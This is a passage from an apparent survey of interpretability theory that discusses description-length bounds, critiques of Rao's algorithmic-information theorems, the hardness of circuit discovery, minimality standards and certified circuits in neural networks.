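A description that is right three-quarters of the time can be less than a fifth as long as the full list, but removing each further error adds more length than removing the last. Halving the length of a perfect description would mean accepting an error rate of about 11%.

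These figures depend on the facts being independent. If the 1,000 facts were 100 groups of ten identical facts, every bit count in the table would be a tenth as large. If a single rule generated them all, a description could be both short and exact. The argument therefore gives a minimum length only when we know how much independent information the behaviour contains, and nobody has measured this for a language model.

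### What the algorithmic-information theorems assume

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to establish general limits using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The central theorem is that any explanation substantially simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model's function, so the function couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

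The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, which may be on an input nobody would use. Rao's first bound has the same weakness, because it limits only the worst error on any input. By that measure, if all wrong answers count equally, an explanation that is wrong on one input scores as badly as one that is wrong on every input.

The theorem also concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, which may be far lower than the size of the network. A network with a billion weights might compute a function that one line of code describes exactly. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and compressing a network gives only an upper limit on it. We therefore can't use the theorem to work out how long an explanation of a particular transformer has to be.

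Another of Rao's theorems does concern substantial error. It states that for a function that assigns a random yes or no to every string of n bits, almost any explanation shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Random functions do lack short, accurate descriptions, but the theorem covers too wide a range of explanation lengths. The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that any given one is wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs, which works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 · 2ⁿ bits. For 20-bit inputs, the full table has about 1,049,000 bits, but about 198,000 are enough to reduce the error to 25%, which is the same 0.189 bits per answer as in the table above.

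Rao also studies functions whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. One can describe such a function approximately by dividing the input space into a grid and recording one value per cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A description of that length is enough, but a shorter one may exist. Rao then states a minimum error for every such function at a given description length. This can't be right, because a constant function meets this condition and has a short, exact description. The proof uses an upper bound on how much a function can vary within a region as if it were a lower bound.

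The counting argument shows that, for the hardest functions, description length grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a cube is divided into ten cells per side, a function with a slope of 1 can either rise to 0.05 or fall to −0.05 at the centre of each cell. Any two of these functions differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no single description can be within 0.04 of both. With three inputs there are 1,000 cells and 2^1,000 functions, so some of them need about 1,000 bits. With six inputs, some need about a million. These functions are hard to describe because whether they rise or fall in one cell is unrelated to what they do in the others. The average of six numbers also has a limited slope, but it takes only a few words to describe.

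Rao proves that, beyond some length, each extra bit of explanation reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This is true of any function with a finite description, because the error is zero once the explanation is as complex as the function. That length could be the point where the error reaches zero, so the theorem doesn't establish diminishing returns for shorter explanations.

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. Even if that holds for rules covering every possible system, a particular system could still have a short, accurate explanation. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. A circuit for a narrow task is meant to be this kind of explanation.

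### Modular addition: a short, exact rule

A neural network's behaviour can have a short, exact description. In modular addition, for example, the task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 100, there are 10,000 pairs of inputs from 0 to 99, and a table of the answers takes about 66,000 bits. The rule "(a+b)%100" gives the same answers and takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character. It describes the behaviour of any network that has fully learned the task, however many weights it has.

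DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how the complexity of networks changes as they learn modular arithmetic. They simplified the weights as much as possible while keeping the change in loss within a set limit, then compressed the result. The compressed size is an upper limit on the complexity of what the network has learned. This size rose while the networks memorised their training examples and fell sharply when they learned the general rule. Networks trained without regularisation, which discourages needlessly complex solutions, memorised the examples but never learned the rule, and their complexity stayed high. The length of a faithful description therefore depends on what a network has learned, not only on its size.

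An exact rule for what a network computes doesn't explain how the network computes it. Wu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yip and others, which found that the hidden neurons in a modular-addition network approximate an integral by adding up many samples of a curve. Yip and others used this account to bound the model's error in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The permutation networks also compute a function with a short, exact rule, yet the best available proof guaranteed 95% accuracy for fewer than half of them.

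A language model presumably combines general rules with many unrelated facts, such as names and dates. None of these theorems establishes the proportions, even for a single task.

### Finding the smallest circuit

A short, faithful circuit may exist but be infeasible to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study this problem in MLP networks, with individual neurons as the parts. They ask whether a given network contains a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the full network on a given input when all other neurons are set to zero.

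This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every input, because then even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. The difficulty remains for shallow networks. If NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, then no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

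Adolfi and colleagues prove that a more modest goal is feasible: finding a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without. Removing neurons one by one in a fixed order eventually turns a working circuit into one that fails, so at some point a single removal breaks it. A binary search finds such a neuron in about 16 tests for a network with 40,000 neurons. The circuit just before that removal is called quasi-minimal, but it may still contain many unnecessary neurons. They argue that ACDC is better suited to this goal than to finding the smallest circuit, which would explain some of the unnecessary parts in the circuits it finds.

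Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to show how much the standard of minimality matters. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The first component outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and the sixth always outputs 0. The exclusive-or of all six outputs is x₂.

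| Standard | What breaks the circuit | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one known part | Components 1–5 | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part | Components 1–3 | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts | Components 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works at all | Component 1 | 1 |

Niels and Iván's objection that a minimality test should consider groups of nodes is about the difference between the second and third rows. A search that removes one part at a time meets the third standard if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. But ordinary faithfulness scores can fall as a circuit grows, as they did in Elimadi's experiment.

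The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. One can also translate the single-input version into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Adolfi and colleagues accept both points but think the experimental evidence so far gives little reason for optimism about trained networks. Their results apply to searches for individual neurons in transformers, since transformers contain MLP layers, but they don't determine how hard it is to find a circuit made of a few attention heads.

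Confirming what a transformer computes can also be difficult. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) examines how many labelled examples are needed to rule out every other function that a given architecture could compute. For some functions, a manageable number is enough in an idealised transformer, but adding one attention head and slightly widening the residual stream can make the same function require exponentially many. Testing inputs and outputs can still give statistical confidence about average behaviour, but a proof about every input may have to use the weights, as compact proofs do.

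### Circuits with certificates

Hadad and colleagues combine circuit search with neural network verification, which uses software to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for a range of inputs. Their search removes a part only if the software can prove that, for every image close to the test images, the outputs of the circuit and the full model differ by no more than a set tolerance.

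They compared this with a search that checks only sampled images. The table shows average circuit sizes, measured in neurons for the handwritten digits and in image filters for the other tasks. The robust share is the percentage of sample-checked circuits that stay within the tolerance for all nearby images.

| Images | Size, samples only | Robust share | Size, certified | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
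| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Runway views | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

In these networks, the certified circuits are all robust and only 2% to 26% larger than those found by the ordinary search. This much stronger guarantee of fidelity takes minutes to compute, whereas the ordinary search takes less than a second.

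Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a continuous range of replacement values for the ablated parts, so the result depends less on the arbitrary choice between zero and mean ablation. These circuits were again about as large as ordinary ones, and slightly smaller for handwritten digits.

The researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is as small as possible. Suppose they find that every faithful circuit must contain D, at least one of A and B, and at least one of B and C. The smallest set that meets these conditions is B and D, so no faithful circuit has fewer than two parts. In some runs, the circuit they found was as small as this kind of limit allowed.

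All these experiments used small vision networks, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models. The input guarantees also cover the circuit's behavior only under small changes to the test images, not on very different images.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees of this local kind to attention mechanisms in pretrained transformers. In one example, a transformer with two attention heads performs a repetition task perfectly. A gradient-based pruning rule would remove the head with the smaller gradient. But under small changes to the input, that head is the one whose attention follows the repeated token, and removing it makes the model less accurate on inputs chosen to cause errors. The certificates describe how a mechanism behaves near a particular input, so they don't establish a complete circuit for the task.

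*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. The method runs the search on random subsets of the dataset and leaves undecided any parts whose inclusion is uncertain. The paper reports that the resulting circuits are smaller than ordinary ones and work better on unfamiliar data. This addresses the instability of circuit searches, but a stable search could still return the same misleading circuit every time.
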